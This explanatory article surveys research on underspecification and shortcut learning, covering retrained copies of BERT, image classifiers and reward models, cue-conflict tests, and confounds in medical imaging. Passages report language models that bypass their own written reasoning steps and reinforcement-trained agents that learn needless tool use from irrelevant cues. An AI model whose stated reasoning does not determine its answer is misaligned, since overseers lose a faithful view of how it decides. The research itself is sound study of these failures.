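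A later study, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023), suggests that the good and bad copies work differently inside. Brown and colleagues took the ten copies that did best on these word-overlap pairs and the ten that did worst, attached the early layers of one copy to the later layers of another, and measured the hybrid's accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs. Joining two good copies, or two bad ones, barely reduced accuracy. Joining a good copy to a bad one also had little effect if the join came early, but accuracy dropped significantly when it came more than three-quarters of the way up. Scattered mistakes would not produce this pattern. Because the study compared only the extremes, it doesn't establish that the other 80 copies fall into two distinct groups.

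### Photographs, genes and medical records

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in several other fields. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also took a bigger model already trained on a much larger image collection and fine-tuned it on ImageNet 30 times. One stress test uses distorted versions of the ordinary test images, and another, ObjectNet, uses photographs of everyday objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

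| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 copies | Bigger model, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, two randomly chosen copies of ResNet-50 would differ by about a tenth of a point on ordinary images and by nearly 3 points on pixelated ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images also did little to predict its accuracy on distorted ones. The spread in accuracy depended heavily on the test, and was small for changes in brightness and for the unusual photographs in ObjectNet. The bigger model was more accurate on every test, but its copies differed more than ResNet-50's when the contrast changed, perhaps because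 ResNet-50's accuracy on that test was only 9%, which left little room to vary.

Two copies of a model with almost the same average accuracy can also disagree about individual images, which can make them poor substitutes for each other. On ObjectNet, two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers for 51% of the images, compared with 25% for ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. Part of the increase is expected, because the copies were wrong on three-quarters of the ObjectNet images and could make different mistakes on the same image.

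The same thing happens without neural networks or random seeds. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Groups of variants often occur together, so researchers usually keep one from each group, and which one they keep hardly affects accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues used data from mostly British volunteers to build 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice of variants. The scores did about equally well on other British volunteers, but their accuracy varied far more on non-British ones. The rank correlation between the scores' accuracy on the two groups was only 0.135. A standard method for choosing variants did slightly better than random choice on the British group and no better on the non-British group.

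A likely reason is that many of the chosen variants only occur alongside the variants that affect eye pressure, and this association may not hold in another population. If so, the scores relied on shortcuts, and nothing in the British data could have shown which scores relied on them most.

The medical imaging results are similar but come from smaller samples. The researchers fine-tuned ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, then tested them on images from a type of camera not used for the training images. The copies' performance varied more on the new camera than on the standard test, and chance would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the patients it gives a 30% risk have the disease. Two of the copies had similar calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on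 the new one. The evidence is weaker for a model that classifies skin conditions. Its accuracy on one skin type varied somewhat more between copies than chance would suggest, but the researchers tested several skin types and call the result exploratory.

Hospital records offer some evidence about why retrained versions of a model differ. A model trained on the records of 703,782 patients in the United States predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. Hospitals take most routine blood samples in the morning and extra ones from patients who need closer monitoring, so the timing and choice of tests carry information about risk. But this information depends on a hospital's routines and could change with them. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions, using five seeds for each of three similar network designs. They then shifted the recorded times and removed the blood tests that weren't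 directly relevant to the kidneys. Performance fell, and the versions spread further apart. Two versions that differed only in the seed changed their decisions mostly at different points in the records.

In a preliminary experiment, the researchers retrained the model without time-of-day data, and its performance on held-out data stayed the same. So there was no structural conflict between ignoring the time of day and performing well on that data.

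The study also tested for gender stereotypes. The researchers pretrained a larger version of BERT five times from scratch and fine-tuned each result 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are, which produced 100 models. Each model compared "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. A model without gender associations should give both comparisons the same rating on average. For each model, the researchers correlated the difference in ratings with the actual share of women in each profession.

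The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, they ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, nearly as wide as the range earlier work had found across entirely different types of model. Accuracy on either task was only weakly related to the strength of the stereotype, so the tasks didn't require a strong one, although every copy showed it to some degree. Copies with the same pretraining seed tended to resemble each other, especially on the pronoun task, so part of the difference was already there before fine-tuning.

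### How much of the variation is noise

A test set is a finite sample, so two copies of a model can get different scores without either being better. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a small image classifier 60,000 times. Among the copies trained longest, the highest score was 1.4 percentage points above the lowest. But when he split the test images into two halves, the copies in the top quarter on one half scored only 0.02 points above average on the other, so their success on the first half was almost entirely luck.

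To separate luck from real differences, suppose that whether a copy makes a mistake on one test example is independent of whether it makes one on another. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of copies that get example $i$ wrong. The error rate on $n$ examples would then vary between copies with variance $\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$. If the observed variance is larger, some copies really are better than others on the source of the test images. Jordan proved that the following quantity correctly estimates this real variance on average:

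$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\mathrm{Var}_h\big[\mathrm{err}_S(h)\big] - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\right)$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_S(h)$ is the error rate of copy $h$ on the test set $S$. Jordan applied the formula to 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet. On ordinary images, the observed standard deviation was 0.118 points, but the real one was 0.034. The real figure was 0.179 on ObjectNet and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. The copies were therefore almost equally good on the training source and differed more when the source changed. Jordan's explanation for that increase is incomplete, although an earlier theoretical analysis of a simpler model had predicted something similar.

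The 0.1-point spread that D'Amour and colleagues found on ordinary images was therefore probably mostly noise, which agrees with their own statistical check. Noise can't explain the spread on pixelated images. With 50,000 test images and an accuracy of about 20%, independent errors would give a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points, but the observed value was 2.4. Noise can't explain the BERT results either. Even if the test had included only 100 sentence pairs with subject and object swapped, chance would give a standard deviation of about 4 points, but the standard deviation across the copies was 17.

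Jordan's figures for sketches and ObjectNet are still small in absolute terms. Among 50 networks, he expects an average of one pair to differ by more than a percentage point on sketches. So for some changes in the type of image, the choice of seed has little effect on average accuracy, whereas it had a large effect on heavily distorted images and simple grammar.

Retrained copies aren't guaranteed to be equally accurate on the training source either. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a small dataset of paraphrases. The real standard deviation in accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one, whose training was unstable. Some copies of the larger model were worse overall, so a bad stress-test score from one of them would be weak evidence of underspecification. The protocol therefore checks held-out accuracy first.

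Jordan also replicated the finding that a tiny change to the starting weights can produce about as much variation as a change of seed. He trained pairs of networks with the same seed but multiplied a single starting weight in one of them by 1.001. After long training, the two disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds. Fixing the seed makes a run repeatable, but the result is no less arbitrary, since a tiny change anywhere early in training could have led to a different predictor.

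### Two ways to form a question

The copies of BERT were spread along a range, but in some experiments copies divide sharply between two rules. English speakers turn "My unicorn does move" into a question by moving "does" to the front. A learner could infer the intended rule, which moves the main verb's auxiliary, or a shortcut, which moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. Both rules work for "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait," but they produce different questions from "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." The intended rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the shortcut gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

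Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small language models from scratch with 50 seeds, using only questions on which the two rules agree. Every copy had perfect held-out accuracy. The training data also included statements that the models only had to repeat, and the kind of statements included largely determined which rule the models learned. None of the 50 copies learned the intended rule when no statement had a clause between the subject and its verb, like "who doesn't sing" above, but most did when every statement had one.

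The researchers think a model has to track a sentence's structure to predict the verb after an interrupting clause, and that it can then use the same structure to form questions. The statements never showed how to form a question, yet they changed which question rule the models preferred. The rest of the training data can therefore act like an inductive bias, influencing which rule a model learns when the direct examples fit more than one. A language model that learns "honest" from a few thousand labelled answers has also been trained on a lot of other text, which may push it towards or away from the human concept.

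When Qin and colleagues mixed the two kinds of statement, the outcome depended on the random seed. In some runs, accuracy on the decisive questions kept rising and falling during training while held-out accuracy stayed steady. All the stable runs ended at either 0% or 100% accuracy on those questions.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 80 copies of the model in each of several settings for *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, a follow-up involving some of the same researchers. When 10% of the statements favoured the intended rule, some copies scored 0% on the decisive questions and others scored between 80% and 100%. Copies were more likely to learn the intended rule when more of the statements favoured it, but some still learned the shortcut when every statement did.

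Model size also affected how consistently the models applied a rule. With 90% of the statements favouring the intended rule, most models with three layers scored around 70%, which means they applied neither rule consistently. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0%, which means they were consistently wrong.

An average would hide this. A mean of 80% could come from 80 copies that each get four questions in five right, or from 64 copies always right and 16 always wrong. Someone using a single copy would have a very different experience in each case, and in the second could not tell from the average which kind of copy they had.

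These experiments use artificial sentences and questions chosen to fit both rules, and the vocabulary in the study by Qin and colleagues has only 72 words. The experiments show that training can produce such a split, but the percentages don't measure how often it happens with natural data.

Zhao and colleagues came closer to ordinary language models by using two versions of Alibaba's openly available Qwen2.5, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Training many copies from scratch would have taken too much computing power. Instead, they reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values 80 times and continued training each resulting copy on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies of the smaller model scored close to 0% on a multiple-choice test, and the rest scored at least 25%, the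 level of random guessing. All copies of the larger model scored about 25% or higher.

A copy that scored near 0% on such a test hadn't learned to give its answer in the required form. The experiment therefore tests whether a copy acquires a skill, not which of two rival rules it follows, and the copies kept most of their original weights. It does show that chance can divide copies of a real language model into distinct groups even when their overall training loss varies smoothly. It leaves open whether copies of a much larger model, trained separately from the beginning, would learn a concept differently.

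### Which answer is better

Of all the models that researchers have retrained in this way, reward models come closest to learning human values. A reward model learns from human comparisons to score outputs, and developers then use the scores to train another model, such as a chat assistant. In effect, it is a learned version of the concept "better answer". The usual training method assumes that the probability of people preferring answer $y_2$ to answer $y_1$, for a prompt $x$, depends on the difference between their scores:

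$$P(y_2 \text{ preferred to } y_1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1))}}$$

Training adjusts the scoring function $r$ so that the answers people preferred get higher scores.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task, producing 25 reward models of each size for each task. The tasks included judging summaries of Reddit posts and judging how helpful an assistant's replies were. Accuracy on held-out data hardly varied. On helpfulness, the largest models agreed with the human choice 69.2% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points.

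The researchers then used the reward models to choose answers, as developers do. A language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. Two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different answers more than half the time. This held for both summaries and helpfulness, at all three model sizes.

The reward models had still learned a good deal in common, since two random picks from 16 answers would differ 94% of the time, more often than the models' picks did. Several of the 16 answers may also have been about equally good, in which case it matters little which one is picked. But near-ties don't explain all of the disagreement, because reward models from other pretraining seeds gave the winning answers significantly lower scores than the model that had picked them did. This gap remained at the largest model size.

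Some of the disagreement may also have existed before the situation changed, because two models that are each wrong on 31% of held-out comparisons could disagree on as many as 62% of them. Another experiment gives better evidence that new situations increase disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues used one reward model to train a language model by reinforcement learning, which moves its outputs away from those in the original comparisons. As training went on, the reward models' rankings of its answers agreed less. Agreement fell most when the limit on how far the language model could change was weak, and it was lower between reward models with different pretraining seeds than between those that shared one.

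When copies of a model disagree about a sentence like "the doctor visited the lawyer", at least one of them is wrong. That doesn't follow for helpfulness, because people also disagree about which of two replies is better, and for some pairs the way people use the word "helpful" may not settle the question. The experiment can't distinguish these pairs from those where people would agree and a reward model has learned the wrong rule. If reward models trained with different seeds prefer different replies, they might be resolving a real indeterminacy in different ways. That would be a less serious failure, although the developer would still be leaving the choice to chance.

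Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, found similar instability in a newer model when they trained ten reward models from Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma using the same data and settings. The ten gave widely different scores to a single correct answer about who created Superman. By itself this is weak evidence, because the formula above depends only on the difference between two scores. A reward model could add 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt without changing any preference. Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to their training objective to prevent such shifts.

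Chance can also affect the result after the reward model is finished. Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using the average score of their ten reward models. A larger reward model scored 29% of the copies lower than the model they had started from.

### What retraining can miss

Changing the seed explores only a small part of the set of predictors that fit equally well. McCoy and colleagues started every run from the same pretrained weights, and D'Amour and colleagues found further differences when they pretrained separate copies of BERT. Changing the seed also leaves fixed many other choices that engineers make for convenience, such as the learning rate, batch size and data representation. D'Amour and colleagues therefore describe their method as conservative. A large spread across seeds is good evidence of underspecification, but a small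 spread is only weak evidence that the data determine which rule the model learns.

The number of copies also matters, because a small set can miss a rule that some seeds would produce. If a fraction $p$ of seeds would lead to a different rule, the chance that none of $n$ copies learns it is $(1-p)^n$. For a rule that one seed in ten would produce, five copies would miss it 59% of the time and ten copies 35% of the time, while 80 copies would almost certainly include at least one that learned it. Most experiments that repeat pretraining have only five pretraining runs.

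Agreement between copies doesn't prove that the rule is right. All 100 copies of BERT failed on passive sentences, and all 50 of the small language models learned the wrong question rule when no statement had an interrupting clause. In an example from Eisenstein and colleagues, all the reward models in a group rated a long reply highly even though it didn't answer the question. Agreement between copies is evidence that the data and the inductive bias together favour one rule. Only a comparison with human judgements can show whether people follow the same rule.

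Researchers also need to test models in the right situations. D'Amour and colleagues ran a dozen stress tests on 100 copies of BERT, and a copy's score on one test was usually a poor predictor of its score on another, unless both tests targeted the same weakness.

Developers seldom train a frontier model twice because a single run is so expensive. The largest model that researchers pretrained repeatedly in these studies has 3 billion parameters, and much larger models may differ less across seeds. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test result describes one trained model, not the architecture or the training method. This matters for a widely used AI system because its users usually share one set of weights. If that model happened to learn an unusual version of "helpful", all of its users would get it, and there would be no second model trained the same way to compare it with.

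## Networks that rely on the wrong cue, in experiments and in use

Retraining can show that the training data fit more than one rule, but it takes many copies of a model and doesn't show which rule any one copy learned. A cue-conflict test works on a single model. Researchers take two features that both predicted the label in training, make test inputs in which the two features indicate different labels, and check which feature the model's answers follow. In some experiments the two features occur together in ordinary data. In others, researchers add one of them to the training examples, so they know how well it predicted the label and that it has nothing to do with the concept.

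### A cat with an elephant's skin

The best-known conflict image, a picture that combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, has the outline of a cat and the wrinkled grey skin of an elephant. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made it for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* using style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. They showed 1,280 conflict images, covering 16 kinds of object, to people and to four image classifiers trained on ImageNet. In ordinary photographs a cat's shape comes with a cat's fur, so the classifiers could have learned to use either. For the cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and none of its top three answers was a cat.

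The usual score for this test, called shape bias, is the percentage of answers that match the shape, out of those that match either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. The researchers then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%, so the architecture could learn shape when the data required it.

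These classifiers are now very old, and later researchers have questioned what the test measures. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that style transfer covers both the object and the background with texture, and that the texture often contains pieces of outline. The human participants also answered by clicking silhouette icons, which may have pushed them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the background texture raised shape bias about as much as training on repainted images did.

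Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many of the original images are hard to recognise. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, people's agreement was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures. The shape bias score also doesn't measure how well a model recognises either one. A model that identifies 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has the same shape bias as one that identifies 80% and 20%.

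Burgert and colleagues weakened one kind of information at a time, rather than putting cues in conflict, and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A three-by-three grid mostly destroys the overall outline, while a six-by-six grid also breaks up smaller parts. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original images.

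| | Shuffled, 3 × 3 | Shuffled, 6 × 6 | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost the most accuracy when small parts of the image were scrambled, and the researchers conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, not texture. That is a reasonable reading, but scrambling also creates false edges, which could themselves lower accuracy. The two tests also measure different things, since a network might follow texture whenever texture and shape disagree, yet still do fairly well without texture when the shape remains. Smoothing the texture reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by a fifth and people's hardly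 at all. Whether or not "texture" is the right word, the older networks depended more than people do on small-scale patterns.

### Current vision models

Training on language seems to bring models closer to people on this test. Vision-language models join an image encoder to a language model so users can ask questions about a picture. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) found shape biases between 52.9% and 73.8% when such models chose from a list of labels, far above ResNet-50 and well below people. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image encoders still favoured texture on a similar test, while encoders trained with language guidance shifted towards shape.

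Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, tested recent open models on seven other conflicts between cues and collected ten human answers for every image. The conflict most similar to texture against shape combines the coarse light and dark areas of one picture with the fine detail of another. Other images show two objects side by side, or the name of one object printed over a picture of another. The table shows how often people and three of the models chose the cue named first.

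| Conflict | People | Gemma-4-12B | InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse pattern or fine detail | 79.5% | 44.1% | 60.4% | 55.8% |
| Pictured object or printed word | 67.5% | 93.4% | 56.7% | 88.0% |
| Left or right | 51.2% | 72.2% | 47.2% | 53.3% |
| Top or bottom | 50.5% | 69.1% | 34.8% | 62.3% |
| Foreground or background | 59.5% | 51.9% | 54.4% | 52.9% |

The models recognised at least one of the conflicting objects in nearly every image, so a failure to recognise the objects doesn't explain the differences. The models also differed from one another. Even within the Qwen3.5 family, the share of answers that followed the object rather than the word ranged from 29.4% to 96.5%, depending on the model's size. The human figure for coarse patterns needs careful interpretation, because people see less fine detail when an image is small or far away.

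Some of these images have no intended answer. A picture with a dog on the left and a clock on the right shows both, so a preference for one side isn't a mistake about what a dog is. When asked explicitly for the object or the word, the four models that Gavrikov and colleagues examined most closely gave the requested one over 96% of the time. Asking for the coarse pattern helped much less, raising its share by 7 to 15 percentage points.

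In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), researchers wrote "DOG" across a line drawing of a cat and asked seven models to name the animal they saw. Six answered "Dog" in all 50 trials, and the seventh, Grok 4 Fast, answered "Cat" 12 times when asked in English. Fifty trials with one sparse drawing reveal little about photographs, where the models in the table usually relied on the object. But the instruction asked for the animal, so "Dog" is wrong in a way that choosing the left-hand picture isn't.

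### Why one cue wins

The most obvious influence on which cue a network learns is how well the cue predicts the label. Small patches of a photograph predict it surprisingly well. The 2018 study by Geirhos and colleagues included a network that could use only squares of 9 by 9 pixels, and not their spatial arrangement. The correct ImageNet label was among its top five answers 70.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. A network can therefore remove most of its error before it learns how the parts of an object fit together.

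Cues also differ in how easily a network can extract them. When several rules fit the data equally well, training tends to favour the one simplest for the network, which is known as simplicity bias. A related effect, gradient starvation, occurs when a network learns one feature so well that little error remains to make it learn another.

A classifier with two features is enough to show how this works. Let the correct label $y$ be either $+1$ or $-1$. Suppose an easy feature always equals $3y$ and a hard one always equals $y$, so that each is a perfect cue and the larger number stands for greater ease. The classifier multiplies the features by weights $w_e$ and $w_h$ and adds the results. Its margin, which measures how strongly it favours the correct label, is $m = 3w_e + w_h$. With the usual loss, $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$, training changes the weights at the rates

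$$\frac{dw_e}{dt} = \frac{3}{1+e^{m}}, \qquad \frac{dw_h}{dt} = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

Both weights start at zero, and the easy feature's weight grows three times as fast. Both rates also contain the factor $1/(1+e^m)$, which shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident. By the time the margin reaches 5, this factor has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.007, and learning has almost stopped. The weights are then $w_e = 1.5$ and $w_h = 0.5$, so the easy feature contributes 4.5 to the margin and the hard one only 0.5. Without the easy feature, $w_h$ would have to reach 5 to produce the same margin. When the two cues conflict, the classifier follows the easy feature because it contributes nine times as much as the hard one, although both were perfect predictors in training.

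The outcome changes if the easy feature is sometimes wrong in training. On those examples the classifier makes large errors, which push $w_h$ up and $w_e$ down, so the hard feature keeps receiving a training signal. A large network can instead memorise the exceptions. Real networks also learn their features during training instead of receiving them ready-made, so the arithmetic illustrates the mechanism but does not predict its strength.

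Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, planted an extremely easy cue in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They changed one pixel in every training image, using the same position and colour for all the images in a class. A ResNet-18 trained on the original images classified 94.0% of unaltered test images correctly, but one trained on the altered images classified only 15.6% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The objects were still clearly visible in the altered images, since a network trained on the originals labelled 99.5% of them correctly.

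The researchers also moved the changed pixels onto other images, so that pixel and object usually indicated different classes. The network trained with the pixels predicted the pixel's class 72% of the time. Its weights had changed less from their starting values than the ordinary network's when it first reached 90% accuracy in training, as one would expect if the pixel was easier to learn. This is a case of underspecification, not structural conflict, because the objects predicted the labels just as well as the pixels did.

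In that experiment the cue was both perfectly reliable and very easy. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) varied reliability and ease separately, using small language models and arithmetic problems with the steps written out. A typical training example is 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96. Numbers wrap round to 0 after 96, so −1 counts as 96. A model can get the final number from the middle step, which takes one operation, or from the original problem, which takes two. To see which route a trained model used, the researchers replaced the 18 with a random number and checked whether the answer changed.

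The researchers varied how well the middle step predicted the answer by corrupting it in 0.1% to 90% of the training examples. With little or no corruption, the models used the middle step. They kept using it even when the original problem had become a slightly better predictor, then switched abruptly to the problem once corruption passed a threshold. When the researchers made the original problem harder by adding an operation, it took more corruption to make the models switch. Reversing the order of the problem and the middle step did not change this pattern, so the deciding factor was complexity, not position.

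The model could also switch cues during training. In one run, the middle step was corrupted in 10% of the examples and the original problem in 1%. The model relied on the middle step at first, then became uncertain whenever the two disagreed, and finally relied on the original problem. This fits the calculation above, in which an unreliable easy cue leaves enough error for the network to learn a harder, more reliable one.

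The easy route was also the one a designer would want, because a written reasoning step is supposed to determine the answer. A preference for easy cues can therefore favour the intended rule. When corruption made the reasoning step less reliable than the problem, the models could predict the answers best by bypassing their own reasoning. This is a structural conflict between predicting accurately and following the intended rule. Wang and colleagues also planted a number in the problem that often revealed the answer, but the direction of the effect they report contradicts their own definition of the measure, so the result is hard to interpret.

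*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) tested whether vision-language models weight cues by their reliability. Each model received a measurement in a picture and a slightly different one in words. The researchers estimated each model's errors on each cue alone and used them to calculate the best possible weights. Across the models, the ideal weight on the picture ranged from 0.15 to 0.54, while the actual weight ranged from 0.01 to 0.49. The two models that were worst at reading the ruler in the picture also fell furthest below their ideal weights. Unreliability can't explain the shortfall, because the ideal weights already account for each model's reading errors. The difficulty of reading the picture could explain it, though the models might also simply favour text.

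### Planted cues in language models and agents

A planted cue can affect which tool an AI agent chooses without making its final answer wrong. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes and makes the behaviour that led to them more likely. The training set had 500 factual questions, for which a web search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, for which running Python code helps. In each training run, the researchers added one irrelevant cue to all the factual questions. They then added the same cue to mathematics problems and counted needless searches.

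| Cue on the factual questions in training | School maths, with cue | School maths, without | Harder maths, with cue | Harder maths, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A line resembling a web-index entry | 40.1% | 0.9% | 22.6% | 2.7% |
| The tag "REFERENCE" | 21.3% | 1.2% | 9.5% | 1.8% |
| An instruction to put the answer between tags | 9.5% | 0.0% | 23.4% | 1.7% |

The largest increase was 39.2 percentage points. Adding a cue to a mathematics problem raised searches by less than two points in agents trained without any cue, so the habit came from training. The web-index line barely changed accuracy, which was 83.0% with it and 84.4% without it on school mathematics, so a developer who checked only the final answers would probably have missed the problem.

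In the reverse experiment, the researchers added code-like cues, such as the opening line of a Python script, to mathematics problems in training and then to factual questions in testing. Needless use of Python changed by between −0.3 and +5.2 points, but it also rose by up to 5.3 points in agents trained without any cue. Training on the code-like cues therefore had almost no effect, unlike training on the search cues, even though both kinds of cue had accompanied their type of question equally reliably.

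Yang and colleagues think the difference comes from what the agents learned. Accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. An agent that never learns to gain reward by using a tool has little reason to connect a cue with that tool. To check whether the wording of the cues also mattered, the researchers swapped them. Code-like cues on factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, and search-like cues on mathematics problems again had almost no effect. So the strong effect needed both a task that the agent was learning and a cue whose meaning suited the tool. The cue's meaning can matter only because of what the language model learned earlier, since only the planted pattern linked "web index" with searching in the 1,000 questions.

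Reasoning traces also contain shortcuts that nobody planted. A language model normally reads everything it has written so far, and *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* describes cases in which the result of an earlier step equals the final answer throughout training, so copying that result is simpler than solving the problem. The paper proves that a model can be perfect on complete traces from the same source as its training data and still fail when given one of the subproblems alone. In its experiments, models that read the full trace failed on problems only somewhat longer than those in training, while models that saw just the current subproblem stayed accurate on much longer ones.

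Robots show the same weakness. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. In simulation, they trained each model on two tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint, so the viewpoint identified the task as reliably as the instruction did. They then tested the models with the instruction for one task and the viewpoint of the other.

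Three of the models, π0, π0.5 and MiniVLA, then attempted the task that matched the viewpoint in 99% to 100% of trials. A smaller model, SmolVLA, never did, but it completed the requested task in only 10% of these trials. All of them trained on the same demonstrations. Replacing SmolVLA's vision-language part usually made it more likely to follow the viewpoint, and the replacement with the best general benchmark scores did badly. For some variants, the results also differed greatly between random seeds.

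The researchers blocked information at one layer at a time to see where the viewpoint took effect. In every model they examined this way, visual information shifted the planned action towards the wrong task in the early layers. The models differed in how much the later layers used the instruction to correct this shift.

A real robot had to place a cup on the left or the right. In the training demonstrations, the cup was purple when it went on the left and green when it went on the right. When the researchers reversed the colours, SmolVLA never followed the colour, and a version with an older vision-language component did so in 17.5% of trials. When they repeated the training with a blue towel in the background of every left-hand demonstration, the figures rose to 27.5% for SmolVLA and 100% for the other version. Each figure comes from a single trained model, so the exact values mean little,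 but the two visual cues together clearly had more effect than the cup alone. During training, the instruction always identified the task, so none of these robots needed a visual cue to do well.

### Cows, hospitals and X-rays

Some networks relied on grass to recognise cows, a cue that no experimenter had added to the photographs. As Geirhos and colleagues recount in their 2020 review, researchers discovered this by testing networks on cows in unexpected places, such as a beach, where the networks often failed to recognise them. One network described an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. The animal is clearly visible in most photographs, so a network could label them correctly without using the grass. Underspecification is therefore the likelier explanation for this reliance on grass, although grass would add real information if the animal were distant or blurred.

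The pneumonia classifier mentioned earlier did well on X-rays from the hospitals that had supplied its training images but surprisingly badly on those from new hospitals. The researchers found that it could identify the hospital system an X-ray came from almost perfectly, for example from a metal token that appeared in the scans. Pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals than at others, so the hospital helped to predict the diagnosis.

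Suppose, using invented numbers, that a certain shadow on the lung is three times as common in patients with pneumonia as in other patients. At a hospital where 30% of patients have pneumonia, a patient with this shadow has a 56% chance of having pneumonia. At a hospital where 1% have it, the chance is 3%. The best predictor on the combined data would therefore give different answers for identical lungs at the two hospitals, which makes this a structural conflict.

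The network's ability to identify the hospital doesn't prove that it used this information in its diagnoses. Gerigk and colleagues trained their robots to stop following the visual cue, but could still read the cue from the models' internal activity. The pneumonia classifier probably did use the hospital, since it performed poorly at new ones, but the many other differences between hospitals could also explain those results. A stronger test would add or remove the token while leaving the lungs unchanged, as researchers did with ink beside moles.

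DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reported a similar problem in 2021 in networks trained to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Early in the pandemic, developers often took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and those of other patients from another, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the diagnosis. The networks did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals, and maps of the pixels that influenced their answers highlighted text markers and the edges of the image as well as the lungs. An X-ray often can't show whether a patient has COVID-19, but the source of the image predicted the label almost perfectly. The most accurate predictor on such a dataset has to use the source, so this too is mainly a structural conflict.

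More recent medical results are less clear-cut. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on five collections of medical images, then removed the colour at test. Accuracy fell substantially on most of them, though not on chest X-rays, which have no colour. Colour can be medically informative, for instance in a stained tissue sample, but it can also vary with the camera or the laboratory. The test therefore showed that the networks used colour, but not whether they should have.

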